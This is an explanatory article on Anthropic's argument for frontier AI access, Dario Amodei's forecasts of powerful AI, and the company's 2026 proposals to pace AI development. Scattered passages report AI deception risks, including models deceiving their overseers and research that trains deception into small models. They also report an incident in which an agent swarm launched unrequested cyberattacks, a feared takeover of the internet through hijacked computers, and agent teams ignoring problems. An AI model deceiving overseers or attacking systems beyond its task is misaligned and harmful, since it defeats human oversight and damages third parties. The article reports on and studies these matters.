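# Anthropic's position on AGI timing, frontier access and racing for the sake of safety

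## The 2023 argument that safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes Claude, a family of large language models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in 2021 because they wanted a developer that put safety more clearly first, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Two of the founders, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, are its chief executive and president. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which legally requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its shares began trading in November 2026, and the company was worth $1.75 trillion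 at the close of the first day.

Anthropic holds that very capable AI may arrive soon and may be catastrophic, but it builds such AI anyway. It explained why at length in *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023. The essay's central claim is that people who want to make AI safe must work on frontier models, the most capable models in existence at the time. Much of that work concerns alignment, which is making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The essay also uses the term "broadly human-level" AI, which is close to what others call artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks.

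### From rapid progress to frontier models

Anthropic began from the view that AI might transform the world within about ten years, on a scale comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions. Its main evidence was the growth in training computation, the total arithmetic used to make a model. In 2019, several of Anthropic's future founders developed scaling laws, which are empirical rules for predicting how models improve as computation, data and size grow. At the time, they could still name missing abilities that might block progress, including logical reasoning, long-term memory and handling images as well as text. By 2023, Anthropic judged that models had overcome some of these obstacles. Training a model also still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so developers could spend more. Anthropic thought this view was more likely than not to be right, but acknowledged that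 its line of work might bias its judgment.

Anthropic next claimed that nobody knows how to train a very capable system to behave well reliably. It compared people overseeing a system more competent than themselves to chess novices, who can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves. It also argued that rapid progress could disrupt employment and the balance of power between nations, and draw companies or governments into races in which they deploy untrustworthy systems. Developers had already seen smaller failures, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic doubted that fixing these would solve the later problems, since some might appear only in systems clever enough to deceive people.

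Anthropic favored an experimental approach to safety research because it thought the range of possible systems and failures was too large to explore "from the armchair alone". It recalled that researchers had long worried, on theoretical grounds, that neural networks would get stuck in poor solutions during training, but had not anticipated adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that fool a network.

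None of this yet calls for a large model, and Anthropic admitted as much. One could imagine a world in which small models serve well enough for safety experiments. Anthropic did not believe that we live in that world, because large models differ in kind from small ones and can change suddenly as they grow. It gave four more specific reasons:

- Many of the gravest dangers may arise only in systems near human level, and researchers can make little headway on them without such systems.
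- Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic named Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge.
- The models that matter most are future ones, so researchers need to know how safety methods and model properties change with scale.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, the world will need compelling evidence, and Anthropic expected that only large models could supply it.

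In a footnote, Anthropic argued that safety research needs more than API access, which lets outside researchers send prompts to a company's model and read the replies. It wrote that it had to develop AI systems internally to do work involving interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network is computing, and it requires access to the network's internal values. Fine-tuning changes a model through further training, and reinforcement learning changes it by rewarding some outputs over others. Anthropic also wanted an organisation with practice in moving safety findings into real products quickly.

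Anthropic acknowledged that research with a safety motive might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and said that it must make every effort to avoid this. But it also argued that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers with systems far behind the frontier and slow their work dramatically. It called weighing these risks a balancing act. Its precautions in 2023 included keeping most capabilities research unpublished and, for a time, holding back the first Claude. It also promised to tie future development to safety standards, a promise that became its Responsible Scaling Policy later that year.

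Safety research can also make AI more capable, so holding back capabilities papers does not fully solve the problem. When Anthropic shared the essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed to Hyena, a neural network design from a Stanford laboratory that aimed to match existing language models with much less computation. Its designers credited interpretability research as an inspiration. An Anthropic employee replied that the company does not assume that any research area is safe to publish and weighs each release separately.

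### The compute estimate

Anthropic based its forecast on growth in the computation used to train AI models. It said OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, used about 250 times as much as GPT-2, from 2019. It guessed that the best models of 2023 had used 50 times as much as GPT-3. Trends in spending and in the cost of computing suggested a further increase of around 1,000 times over the next five years.

To compare these factors one needs the form of a scaling law. In a simplified version, a model's prediction error *L* falls as training computation *C* rises:

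*L* = *a* · *C*^(−*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Multiplying *C* by *k* multiplies the error by *k*^(−*b*), whatever the starting point. Equal ratios of computation are therefore equal steps, and a step's length is the logarithm of its ratio. The 250-fold step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 has length log₁₀ 250, or about 2.4. A thousandfold increase has length 3, about 1.25 times the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If *b* is 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, the 250-fold increase cuts the error by about 24 per cent and the thousandfold increase cuts it by about 29 per cent.

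Anthropic described the coming jump as "significantly larger" than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. On a logarithmic scale it is only a quarter larger, though the difference in raw numbers is greater. On the same scale, it is about three-quarters larger than the fiftyfold step from GPT-3 to the models of 2023.

The formula cannot be used to convert a fall in prediction error into the ability to do a lawyer's or a biologist's job. Anthropic openly relied on intuition for this step. Its staff knew how much better GPT-3 was than GPT-2. They imagined a somewhat bigger improvement on the models of 2023, and many of them felt that the result could be human-level performance across most tasks. Most of the disagreement inside the company concerned this step. Anthropic therefore claimed only that the public facts jointly support a "greater than 10%" likelihood of broadly human-level AI within the next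 decade, or by 2033. The calculation ignored improvements in algorithms, and including them would have brought the date closer. Dario Amodei later made much bolder forecasts.

The part about computation has held up well so far. A factor of 1,000 in five years is about fourfold growth a year. According to Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks trends in AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of four to six. Five years at that rate would multiply it by about 3,100. But the pace may not last the full period. Some of the growth has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI estimates that runs beyond about nine months are not worthwhile, a limit that frontier developers would reach around 2027. They could make up the difference by using more chips.

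### Three scenarios

A ten per cent chance is enough to justify preparation, but the right kind of preparation depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Anthropic declined to predict how hard it would be and divided the possibilities into three groups.

In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and the remaining risks are misuse, automation and shifts in international power. Anthropic's alignment work would then mostly bring forward the benefits of AI, and the company might turn towards helping policymakers. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific effort can avert it. Anthropic would try to identify the dangers, and to find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so such systems should not be built.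 Anthropic would gather evidence that safety techniques cannot work and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. In a slightly less pessimistic case, the world might put its collective effort into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime.

Readers on LessWrong asked how likely Anthropic thought each scenario was. An employee answered that the company had no official distribution, but that views inside it averaged out to near "a uniform prior over possibilities", or roughly equal weight on each. The employee called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying" and added that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against it.

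The case for frontier work depends heavily on the intermediate scenario. If alignment is easy, Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes little difference to whether a catastrophe happens, as the company wrote. If alignment is impossible, the techniques fail and the work is valuable only as a warning. That warning would be hard to give in time because, as Anthropic observed, the most pessimistic worlds might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A model that passed even very hard tests could be safe or deceptive, and Anthropic saw interpretability as perhaps the only way to tell which.

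The 2023 essay did not say what would trigger a warning or how the warning would lead governments or rival companies to stop. A critic in the LessWrong discussion objected to this, arguing that the world in which Anthropic warns everybody in time and the world in which it is too late are "pretty close together". The critic was replying to an Anthropic employee, who had written that the first goal in most pessimistic scenarios was to recognise that one was in them, which was itself very difficult. The employee had suggested that models might attempt deception before they are any good at it, which would give researchers a chance to catch them early. Researchers could also deliberately supervise a weak model poorly, see whether misalignment develops, and measure how the result changes with the model's ability and the strength of the supervision.

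### Does the research need the leading model?

That last proposal counts against the claim that safety research must happen at the frontier, because it depends on models much less capable than their overseers. The essay also describes other research on small models, and a university could do a fair amount of it. Anthropic planned to deliberately train harmful traits such as deception into small models to isolate and study them, and said it would not do this with models capable of serious harm. Its interpretability researchers had made their early progress on small language models, where they found a mechanism that seems to drive much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

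The evidence on the other side concerns abilities that small models lack. The standard illustration, from an Anthropic paper that came up on LessWrong, is three-digit addition. Small models got almost none of the sums right, but past a certain size, accuracy rose to about 80 per cent. Somebody who studied only the smaller models could not have examined this ability. If deception or long-range planning appears in the same way, experiments on models below the threshold could miss it entirely.

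But a threshold only gives researchers a reason to have a model above it, and that model need not be the best in the world. An Anthropic employee has said that the abrupt changes seen so far tend to take place over order-of-magnitude increases in computation. If computation grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. A laboratory six months behind the leader would be using a bit less than half the leader's computation and, by this estimate, would usually see the same broad phenomena. The employee did not rule out much sharper jumps, and some changes do happen quickly within a single training run. Still, the estimate supports staying near the frontier more than it supports leading.

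This test gives different results for Anthropic's four reasons. Constitutional AI and debate need a model that can follow an argument and criticise an answer. Constitutional AI already worked on the models of early 2023, so this reason now requires only a capable model, not necessarily the newest. Studying how safety properties change with scale requires a series of models, most of them smaller than the newest, but the newest is the best check on whether a trend from the smaller ones continues.

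The case for doing safety research on frontier models is strongest when the danger is new. The first system to approach human level in a hazardous ability will be a frontier model at that time, and a year's delay in studying it could be harmful if developers deploy it immediately. Frontier access also matters for gathering evidence that a model is dangerous, because that evidence is most useful before others have built an equally capable model.

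Even if safety research needs frontier models, people outside the developer could do it. Anthropic's footnote shows convincingly that prompts and replies are not enough, but a developer could give outsiders deep access to its systems and staff, so safety researchers would not all have to work for companies that train their own models. Anthropic has since moved some way towards this, and by late 2026 Amodei was promoting the idea of independent evaluators embedded in AI companies. One recent result suggests what outsiders can find without building frontier models themselves. According to ABC News, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely thanks to help from AI.

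Outside researchers can get deep access to a model only if its developer agrees. In 2023 Anthropic could not count on its rivals to open their models to safety researchers, and an outsider cannot easily gain practical knowledge of building safety measures into a working product. These seem better reasons for owning a frontier model than the experimental ones, though they depend on how other companies behave and could weaken if the law required developers to grant access.

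A critic on LessWrong accepted much of Anthropic's premise about surprises but argued that, if nobody can predict which abilities a larger model will have, the prudent course is to stop scaling and work out what changed between, say, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Explaining harmless surprises would, on this view, give some reason to trust a company with dangerous ones. Another reader, looking back in 2026, thought the chance to do this had probably passed, because the latest gains in capability were too diffuse to identify as clearly as a new skill in arithmetic. The critic's objection has force against the essay as written, because Anthropic argued for having large models but said little about why it could not spend longer on each one before training the next. Anthropic's best answer is that rivals would not have waited.

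Others in the discussion were more sympathetic but noticed that only people who have worked with large models can know how many important phenomena are absent from small ones. The people best placed to judge whether frontier research is necessary are therefore those already doing it, whose jobs and shares depend on the answer.

In 2024 the head of one of Anthropic's safety research groups stated this conclusion more strongly in *The Checklist*, a personal account of what the company needed to accomplish. *The Checklist* said that Anthropic's safety work depended in large part on access to frontier technology and that, subject to safety constraints, staying close to the frontier was "perhaps our top priority" for the period before AI could replace people in all remote work. The author worried, as any competitive AI developer would, about failing to find enough computing power or missing a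 change in methods.

By January 2026 Anthropic was also giving a different justification. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, calls the company's position a "calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. The passage refers readers to the 2023 essay, but this argument would hold even if every safety experiment worked well on a small model. It does assume that powerful AI is coming regardless and that Anthropic's own efforts do not bring it much closer.

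## Dario Amodei's forecasts of powerful AI

Anthropic's bet depends partly on when very capable AI will arrive. In 2023 the company said only that there was a more than 10 per cent chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years. Dario Amodei has since given much earlier dates for an even more capable kind of system. He defined that system in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about what the world could gain from AI.

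### What Amodei means by powerful AI

Amodei dislikes the term AGI, which he considers imprecise and burdened with science fiction. He writes instead of "powerful AI", meaning a model with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and write difficult software from scratch.
- It can use every interface open to a person working remotely, including video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, with more skill than the most capable people.
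- It carries out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own and asks for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its developer can run millions of copies on the hardware that trained it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do.

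Amodei summarizes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about risks, where he imagined a country of 50 million. In June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential* described a country of 100 million.

### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei expects powerful AI to produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He borrows from economics the idea that hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes. He applies the same idea to AI by asking how much extra intelligence helps with a task, and what limits progress on it once intelligence is plentiful.

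Amodei thinks biology would gain a great deal from powerful AI because most of the field's progress comes from a few discoveries. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress. One of his examples is CRISPR, a method of editing genes. Biologists knew of the bacterial system behind it in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool, so cleverer researchers might have done it sooner. The same few people also tend to make such discoveries repeatedly, often in projects nobody thought promising. Amodei concludes that AI could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold by doing the whole job of a biologist, including designing experiments and telling robots or people how to run them. Many of the discoveries do not depend on each other, so AI could pursue them in parallel.

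Making major discoveries at ten times the usual rate for 5 to 10 years gives 50 to 100 years of progress only if the rest of biology speeds up too. If major discoveries account for half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, each year brings 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 years of progress, and 5 to 10 years bring about 28 to 55. Amodei avoids this lower estimate by arguing that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries.

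He also describes limits on what intelligence alone can achieve. Cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months and human trials often take years. Clean data are scarce. Some systems are chaotic, so even an enormous increase in computing power makes them predictable only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits, corruption and distrust of new treatments are further limits. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, though not around the laws of physics. He is "very skeptical" that anyone could make 100 years of progress in one.

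Clinical trials are the hardest of these limits to reconcile with his forecast. In 2024 Amodei argued that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, which makes their benefits hard to detect. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he estimated about a year for a drug that works really well. By June 2026 he was stressing that drug candidates typically take seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory system, and that without reform AI would "jam or overload" it. At that speed, a drug that AI discovered in the third year of the decade would reach patients at the end of it, so the forecast is more plausible for discoveries than for treatments in use.

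Other critics think Amodei's forecast is too conservative. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei implicitly assumes progress mostly stops at the level of the geniuses. Amodei had partly answered this in a 2024 footnote, where he argued that AI will probably help build better AI, but that other bottlenecks will limit what the extra intelligence can achieve. That is a reasonable guess about the first few years but a weaker one about the whole decade, since systems far more capable than any scientist might build much faster laboratories.

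### The dates and their hedges

Amodei has given two main reasons for expecting powerful AI soon. In January 2026 he extrapolated from the scaling laws, writing that if the trend of the past decade continued, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI surpasses people at essentially everything. The same month, in a Davos conversation transcribed by the World Economic Forum, he described a loop in which models good at coding and AI research help build the next model, which then speeds up the work again. He was unsure how fast the loop would close, because AI cannot speed up every part of it. Developers still need chips, factories to make them and time to train each model.

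Amodei's statements at Davos a year earlier come from a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Windows Central. In March 2025, Anthropic gave dates for powerful AI in its recommendations to the White House (Anthropic, 2025) and in its public announcement of them.

| Date and source | Forecast | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Amodei's essay on benefits | "could come as early as 2026" | "there are also ways it could take much longer" |
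| January 2025, interview at Davos, in Windows Central | Better than people "in almost everything" within two to three years (the outlet's paraphrase) | "I don't know if it'll be 2027"; "plausible it could be longer than that" |
| March 2025, Anthropic's submission | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | "Based on current research trajectories" |
| March 2025, Anthropic's announcement | "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | "we expect" |
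| January 2026, Davos, World Economic Forum transcript | Better than people at everything in "maybe one to two years" | "maybe a little longer than that" |
| January 2026, Amodei's essay on risks | "could be as little as 1–2 years away" | "it could also be considerably further out" |
| June 2026, Amodei's essay on policy | "likely" after "only a year or two longer" of scaling | "If these scaling laws continue" |

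The March 2025 announcement is the boldest of these forecasts, and it overstates its source. Anthropic attributed the forecast to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei had said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer, and the submission itself kept the word "could".

The dates have also moved later. In 2024, Amodei gave 2026 as the earliest date. In June 2026, he wrote "a year or two", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028, the latest date in any of these forecasts. His confidence rose over the same period, from "could" to "likely". In January 2026, he slightly blurred the change in dates by presenting "1–2 years away" as something he had written in 2024, when he had named a calendar year.

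At Davos in 2026 the moderator asked Amodei whether he stood by his forecast of 2026 or 2027. Amodei answered that he did not think the date would be "that far off". Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade. He thought coding and mathematics would be easier to automate because a computer can check the results, whereas a prediction in chemistry or physics may need an experiment. He also thought AI might lack an ingredient or two needed to pose good questions and form new theories. Hassabis later moved closer to Amodei's forecast. By October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal in *'It's Soon'* (2026).

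### The forecast in December 2026

The earliest year Amodei named for powerful AI is almost over. No public model meets his whole definition, but several parts of it have been met.

AI can solve open problems in mathematics. In November 2026, AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. That month OpenAI also released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4 (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists objected to AI companies' pursuit of famous problems but accepted that AI can now solve major ones.

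AI is close to writing difficult software from scratch. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put AI's share of the programming for Anthropic's products at 90 per cent in January. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by Engineer's Codex, reports that later in the year GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of new code in about three and a half months, with one engineer driving most of the work. But that engineer had a supporting team and an existing program to copy, so this was not quite difficult software from scratch. It also falls short of Amodei's guess at Davos that models might do most or all of a software engineer's job within 6 to 12 months, a period that ends in January 2027. Critics have no agreed test for whether AI can write extremely good novels. Proofs and programs also do not establish that AI surpasses Nobel laureates in most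 fields, because these are the areas Hassabis expected to be easiest to automate.

AI agents can now use most of the interfaces of a remote worker, but not with the skill that Amodei specified. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested agents on real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its newest public model, Claude Fable 5.2. The model still fails on nearly three projects in five, and matching one professional is an easier standard than Amodei's, which is to surpass the most capable people in the world.

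On autonomy, the best measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. In *Dario Amodei — The Adolescence of Technology*, skybrian quoted Amodei giving a figure of about four hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is a little over three working days, so AI has reached the "hours" and "days" of the definition but not the "weeks". If the trend held, the horizon would pass a 40-hour week in January 2027 and four such weeks in late August. Even then, models would fail at half of the tasks of that length, more than one would expect of a smart employee, and METR's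 tasks are mostly in software.

The remaining parts are harder to score. Amodei set no level of performance for controlling laboratory equipment. By his estimate, models already read and wrote at 10 to 100 times human speed in 2024, but he tied the millions of copies to the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. He wrote that these copies could work together "in the same way humans would". According to Anthropic, about 950 copies of Claude searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. However, a researcher told CNN that it was essentially the same finding as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in teams checked less than single agents and more often ignored problems.

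Nobody can yet judge the forecast for biology, because its 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI exists. There is some evidence about the slow final stage of drug development. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of a lung scarring drug that the company found with AI. Phase 3 is normally the last stage before approval, which the lead investigator expects to take three to four years if things go well. That is much longer than the year Amodei allowed for a very effective drug.

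All these scores are for public models. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies hold far more powerful ones. The forecast was about when powerful AI would exist, not when customers could buy it, so outsiders might learn of its arrival late.

### Why early dates matter to Anthropic's argument

Safety work is more urgent if powerful AI arrives soon. Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei warned in June 2026 that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a country of geniuses in that time. He thought governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

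The promised benefits also make delay costly. If powerful AI would lead to cures for most diseases, postponing it by a year postpones those cures, and some patients will die in the interval. One can compare this cost with the danger. Let *D* be the number of deaths a year that the cures would prevent, *t* the delay in years, *P* the number of people whom a catastrophe would kill, and *r* the amount by which the delay reduces the probability of catastrophe. Counting only lives, the delay is worthwhile if:

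*r* · *P* > *D* · *t*

About 60 million people die each year, and about 8 billion are alive. Even if AI could prevent every death, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than 60 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.75 percentage points. Counting future generations would lower this threshold, and counting the illness and poverty that AI could relieve would raise it. Even so, the harm from delay seems a weak objection to a slowdown that made AI safer, though it is a strong objection if the slowdown failed to do so, for example because rivals carried on. The calculation is much the same whether powerful AI is due in 2027 or 2047. An earlier date mainly changes which patients lose out and how much safety work remains undone when the technology arrives.

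Governments could make up some of the time lost to a slowdown in AI by reforming drug approval. If approval takes seven to eight years, reforms like those Amodei proposes might save patients more time than they would lose from a one-year slowdown.

If powerful AI arrives soon, there will be little time to arrange a slowdown. Amodei said at Davos that he preferred Hassabis's slower timeline and wished the world had five to ten years rather than one or two. When the moderator suggested that he could just slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement with them would be hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he added, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that the two of them could work it out.

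### Interests and accuracy

Amodei has a financial interest in these forecasts. At Davos in 2026, the moderator said Anthropic was raising money at an extraordinary valuation and asked how an independent developer could survive until it had enough revenue. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei answered that more computation makes models more capible, and more capable models earn more. Anthropic's revenue had grown from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. A forecast of powerful AI within two years extends the same trend, so investors who believe it have good reason to fund more computing power now.

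The best reply is that forecasts like his have been fairly accurate. Benjamin Todd, a writer who is more bullish than most, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The public and superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction in other fields, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, but models reached 94 per cent by September.

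This record is good evidence against the charge that company leaders grossly exaggerate. It does support a modest correction to their forecasts, and Amodei's own dates have slipped by about a year. But it cannot rule out that the forecasts are partly self-fulfilling. Models improve as developers add computation, and investors pay for that computation partly because they believe forecasts like Amodei's. His predictions would look equally accurate whether he foresaw the progress or helped to finance it.

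## How Anthropic's conduct at the frontier changed, 2022 to 2026

If forecasts of powerful AI help fund its development, a company that fears the technology needs a good reason to compete in building it. Amodei's reason is what he calls the "race to the top", a strategy of using competition for staff, customers and reputation to get rivals to copy Anthropic's safety practices.

### The race to the top

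In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives recruitment as his main example. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. When such a candidate accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always "become much more interested in X". Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

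Interest in a practice falls short of adopting it. Amodei names neither a practice nor a company, so outsiders cannot check his story. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may cite a practice partly to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters to recruits.

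There is better evidence from embedded evaluators, outside safety reviewers with employee-like access inside an AI company. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that he supported the idea, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Later that month, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, called for similar steps across the industry. This fits the strategy's prediction, though public alarm about AI may have influenced the other companies as much as Anthropic's example did.

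Amodei says the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", a tension Anthropic had acknowledged in more general terms in 2023. In a footnote he adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind. Leading is therefore worthwhile only if the extra influence on rivals' safety outweighs the harm from accelerating the field, and Amodei does not estimate either effect.

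### From holding models back to setting records

Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It released Claude in March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

In September 2023 Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which defined levels of danger loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Anthropic promised that if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards, it would stop scaling them up or delay their deployment until adequate safeguards were ready. It did not wait for rivals to make the same promise.

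The third version of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Some thresholds set in 2023 may well make little sense three years later. But a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind and pausing is expensive, which is when a flexible policy gives the least assurance.

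Two months later, in April 2026, Anthropic did hold back a model. Citing a leap in hacking ability, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction therefore gave defenders about two months before the public had a comparable model.

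In 2022 Anthropic held back a model that was ahead of the public frontier, but on 9 November 2026 it released one, Claude Fable 5.2, two months after its chief executive had asked the industry to slow down. Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain was equivalent to roughly four months of progress. Eight days after the release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

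### The call for a slower pace

Anthropic's public position changed in stages during 2026. In June it published *When AI Builds Itself*, on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors faster and may eventually build them themselves. The same month, Amodei asked for mandatory testing of models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He thought tougher regulation might be necessary later.

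On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. His second was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and that were unrelated to their task. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a persistent network of hijacked computers. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

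Amodei proposed a plan with three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some kinds of agreement are legally difficult and would need government support.
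3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. The United States keeps its export controls in the meantime.

Pacing in this sense means that companies continue training but take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so.

Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense when others proposed it in 2023, because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying alignment on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

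This weakens part of Anthropic's 2023 case for frontier access. If current models already show enough of the most serious problems to occupy researchers for a year or two, the next model adds less to safety research than earlier ones did, and the case for building it depends more on what rivals will do.

Amodei still rejects a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop developing it if the company no longer believed this could be done safely.

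By his own figures, the plan would be hard to carry out within the democratic world. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), he puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A slowdown of one to two years would use up that lead unless China also slowed or export controls held it back. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) notes that the November essay mentions international coordination only sparingly. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks many years of slowdown are necessary and that coordination with China is therefore probably unavoidable.

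The second pacing essay, published on 30 November, turned the plan into an outline for American legislation with five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties test frontier models. The government can block releases, and also training and internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
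- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company must admit them.
- **A speed limit.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The law blocks the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

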